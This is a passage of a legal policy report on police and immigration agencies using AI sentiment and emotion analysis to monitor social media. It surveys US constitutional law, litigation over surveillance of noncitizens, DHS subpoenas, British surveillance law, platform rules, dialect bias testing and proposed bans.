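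The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, usually requires police to get a warrant before they read private messages. But the Supreme Court said in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. An officer can therefore read the resident's public post without a warrant, and can probably score it with software without one too.

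The best argument against this comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Each of the phone owner's movements might have been visible in public, but together they revealed far more than any passer-by could learn. A chart of someone's moods over five years might also reveal more than any single post. However, phones produce location records automatically, whereas people choose to publish their posts, and courts do not yet seem to have extended *Carpenter* to public posts.

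The First Amendment generally bars officials from punishing people for opinions they post, however angry, but it allows them to prosecute true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would find the words threatening. An affect classifier estimates how a post sounds to readers, and that estimate is poor evidence of what the writer knew or intended. A high anger score might lead an officer to read a post, but it could not establish that the post was a crime.

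Two further rules concern records:

- **The Privacy Act of 1974** bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the record is pertinent to authorised law enforcement. A count of negative posts without names would probably escape this rule. A chart of one user's anger at ICE would not, unless ICE could use the law enforcement exception. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, but not most visa holders.
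- **Federal rules on criminal intelligence systems**, known as 28 CFR Part 23, apply when agencies share intelligence through certain federally funded systems. They bar records of someone's political views unless the information directly relates to crime and there is reasonable suspicion of the person's involvement. A fusion centre that put a critic of data centres into such a system solely because of the critic's opinions would break this rule, though a general bulletin may fall outside it.

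The law enforcement exception is wide, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about an antiwar website's editors because it was no longer pertinent to an ongoing investigation. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., had earlier been more permissive, focusing on whether a record was pertinent when the agency collected it.

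Courts do enforce other parts of the Privacy Act. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, reports that a federal court in New York ruled against the government's personnel office for disclosing millions of employee records. But that suit did not concern monitoring. Employees can also usually find out that the government holds a personnel file on them, while people whose posts a contractor scores may never know that this happened.

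### Proving an injury from being watched

To sue in a US federal court, people must have standing, which means they must show an actual or imminent injury, caused by the defendant, that a court could remedy. Secret monitoring makes this hard, because people usually can't prove that an agency collected their posts.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. The plaintiffs said the programme chilled their speech, but the court held that the programme's existence alone was not enough without a specific harm or threat. A challenge to Section 702, a law allowing intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications, failed for the same reason. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a district court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The Supreme Court agreed in 2013 by five votes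 to four, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their own communications.

Plaintiffs who can show an injury may still lose. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) describes how two documentary film organisations challenged a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts. The appeals court held that the organisations had not shown how winning would repair the harm. The lower court had dismissed the suit on different grounds in its *Memorandum Opinion*, deferring to the broad powers of Congress and the president over immigration.

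In April 2026, the Supreme Court made some of these cases easier to bring with its ruling in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, which concerned an investigation of an anti-abortion organisation by New Jersey's attorney general. The Court found that being the specific target of an investigation supported the organisation's claim of a chilling effect. The decision helps people whom an agency has singled out, such as those who receive a visit or subpoena, much more than residents who haven't been told that an agency has charted their anger.

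### The unions' suit over noncitizens' speech

Three unions whose members include visa holders and permanent residents sued in October 2025 over AI monitoring of noncitizens' speech, and their case has progressed further than that of the film organisations. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the groups representing the unions, alleges that officials look for views the government dislikes and threaten the people who hold them with immigration penalties to silence others. The unions want the court to end the programme.

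The government tried to have the suit dismissed. On its behalf, Clayton and Jude (2026) argued in *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that the unions had not identified any member who was actually under surveillance. They also argued that no reasonable person would hear officials' remarks about monitoring "everyone" as a personal threat, and that public action against a handful of people did not amount to a threat against all noncitizens. They disputed individual cases as well. One member who was worried about a citizenship application had made one account private and deleted another, which they said showed that the member had not complied with any demand to make accounts public.

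Their other main argument was that the court lacked the power to hear the case. US immigration law sends most disputes about deportation to appeals courts after an individual immigration case, and restricts orders that would block deportations in general. Clayton and Jude said the unions were asking for such an order, since the unions defined the programme to include immigration penalties.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026) replied that the unions were challenging surveillance and threats that happen before any deportation case begins. They argued that members suffered from viewpoint discrimination, coercive threats, forced disclosure of their accounts and the loss of speech from colleagues who had fallen silent. Citizens can suffer this last harm too, by losing access to what noncitizens would have written.

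On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had standing and that the court could hear the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* lists no order against the monitoring as of mid-November. Writing for the unions' side, Femia (2026) calls the decision their first major victory in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. The ruling is preliminary, because at this stage a judge mostly assumes that well-supported allegations are true. Hellerstein has not found that the government monitors every noncitizen, or that AI chose anyone for punishment. The case may now proceed to the stage where the unions can demand internal records, which could show whether officials use sentiment or emotion scores.

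The unions have also relied on a related ruling from Washington. *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg paused a State Department policy that let officials deny or revoke visas over work in areas such as fact-checking and content moderation. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, the judge found that the researchers who sued were likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted protected viewpoints. An emotion score would be harder to challenge than a written policy about people like these researchers, because the people scored would first have to discover that the score existed.

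### Subpoenas to identify ICE's critics

DHS can issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for records, without asking a judge first. A company may refuse, and the department then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The account holder can also ask a court to block it, but only if the company warns them in time.

In one case, the department asked Meta to identify the people behind accounts that posted sightings of immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. Lawyers for one account holder argued that the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech and reporting on officials in public, and that the department had used a customs law intended for records about imported goods. The department said it was investigating threats to its agents and interference with their work. It withdrew the demand in January 2026, before the judge ruled, so the account holder stayed anonymous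 but the case produced no decision that other users could rely on. The New York Times (2026) reported the following month on the wider effort to expose anti-ICE accounts.

The government's later use of grand jury subpoenas makes such demands harder to fight. Grand juries work in secret, and courts presume their requests are reasonable. Reddit's argument that its users' speech is protected may still succeed if the request has little connection to a possible crime. The government's best reply is that a grand jury must be able to investigate before anyone can know whether a crime occurred. That argument holds for a specific threat, but it is weaker if the only reason for suspicion is a post criticising ICE.

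A suit filed in July 2026 may be easier to prove because the plaintiffs say they lost a travel privilege, the kind of specific injury that was missing in *Laird*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals allege that DHS collects information about protesters and legal observers, and has retaliated by revoking their access to faster airport screening, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. They also say the department quietly withdrew privacy policies, including one on facial recognition.

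### Britain's approach

British law comes closer to treating the map and the chart differently. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, police need authorisation for "directed surveillance", covert monitoring in a specific investigation that is likely to reveal private information about someone. Under official guidance, a brief look at a public profile normally needs no authorisation, but repeated or systematic viewing to build up a picture of a person may. A chart of the resident's anger would probably need authorisation. A district average probably would not, unless officers opened particular people's accounts to investigate it. A senior police officer, not a judge, gives the authorisation, so the safeguard depends heavily on the police checking themselves.

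Britain has also kept data protection rules similar to the EU's, and its courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights. *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no history of violence. Police had recorded his presence at demonstrations in a database on domestic extremism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the records violated his right to a private life, in part because they revealed his political opinions and the police had no firm limits on how long they could keep them. Unlike in the US cases, Catt did not have to show that the police had punished him.

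### Platform rules

Social media companies can forbid some uses that the law allows. Facebook and Instagram have barred developers from using their data to build surveillance tools since 2017. X's developer rules have long prohibited using its data to monitor protests or to infer sensitive facts about individuals, including their health, ethnic origin and political beliefs. A relief agency's map could comply with these rules. A chart that presents someone's low mood as a sign of illness would break X's rule on health, though X's list does not include anger by itself.

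Social media companies enforce their rules against surveillance inconsistently. They cut off Geofeedia in 2016, after a civil liberties group showed them how Geofeedia was promoting their data to police. In 2024, Dataminr, which had official access to X's data, was still sending Los Angeles police alerts about protests. Dataminr has described its product as a breaking-news service rather than surveillance. The rules do very little to protect protesters if a company can avoid them by describing its alerts as news.

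Companies that collect posts without permission are harder to control. In 2023, Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 users. But in a 2024 case against another company, Bright Data, a US judge ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out. Platforms can therefore act more easily against vendors that use official access or fake accounts than against those that gather what any visitor can see.

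### Whether anyone must test for dialect

No rule in the EU, the United States or Britain seems to require an agency to test how well an emotion model works on different dialects, though some rules require tests for bias or for differences in performance across groups.

Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to use sufficiently representative data, check for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Testing each dialect would be an obvious way to comply for a tool that profiles speakers of several dialects, but the Act doesn't mention it. These requirements also don't cover ordinary mood maps.

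Developers may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to find these errors. The 2026 amendments widened the circumstances in which they can use it, with safeguards such as restricted access and prompt deletion. Orrick notes that this change does not oblige anyone to look for bias. High-risk systems remain subject to a separate duty.

Britain's closest precedent is the *Bridges* case (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the vendor's secrecy about details of its training data did not excuse the police. A force that bought an anger classifier would probably have a similar duty. Given the evidence on African American English, a check for racial bias that ignored dialect would be hard to justify.

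Federal protections in the United States have weakened. In 2024, the Biden administration told agencies to presume that law enforcement's social media monitoring and systems that measure emotions affected people's rights, and to check such systems for discrimination. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025 with a version that still calls for testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, but doesn't mention dialect. In December 2025, the Justice Department also dropped its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations it funds, including police forces. Claims under the Constitution's equality guarantee generally require proof of intent to discriminate, which accidental bias in a vendor's software would not provide.

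### Proposals for new limits

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed banning federally funded police from buying or using tools for population-wide sentiment analysis. The group distinguishes such analysis from following a suspect's public posts. It argues that limited staff and weak software once restricted monitoring, and that scoring everyone shifts police attention from actions to opinions.

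The proposal would ban emotion maps, but its biggest weakness is that it might still let an agency track the anger of one person it already suspected, although emotion models are least reliable for individuals. Sentiment analysis would also be difficult to define. If an officer asked a language model which posts about a protest looked "concerning", the answer might depend heavily on tone without including a sentiment label. A police force that bought finished alerts from a news service could say it was neither using nor buying the tool that produced them.

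Police could object that someone planning an attack may announce it online before they have a suspect to follow. The ban would still let them search for weapons, targets and plans, but it would prevent them from mapping distress after a flood. Congress could allow such mapping in an emergency if the police deleted individual scores, or leave it to relief agencies.

In 2021, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, European data protection authorities proposed a broader ban on AI that infers people's emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health. It could have covered text as well as faces. Supporters could point out that harm depends on what an agency does with an inference, whether it comes from text or a face. But a broad ban would prohibit harmless uses, such as a company sorting customer complaints by tone, and a health exception might not cover a relief agency looking for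 frightened people.

A narrower law could combine the British distinction with the lesson of *Bridges*. Agencies could publish averages for large groups if they tested their models on the dialects and languages those groups use. They would need evidence of a specific danger and a judge's approval to track one person's emotions. Police would object to the delay, though an exception for immediate threats to life would address much of that objection. Civil liberties groups might object that approving the tests would make routine monitoring seem legitimate.
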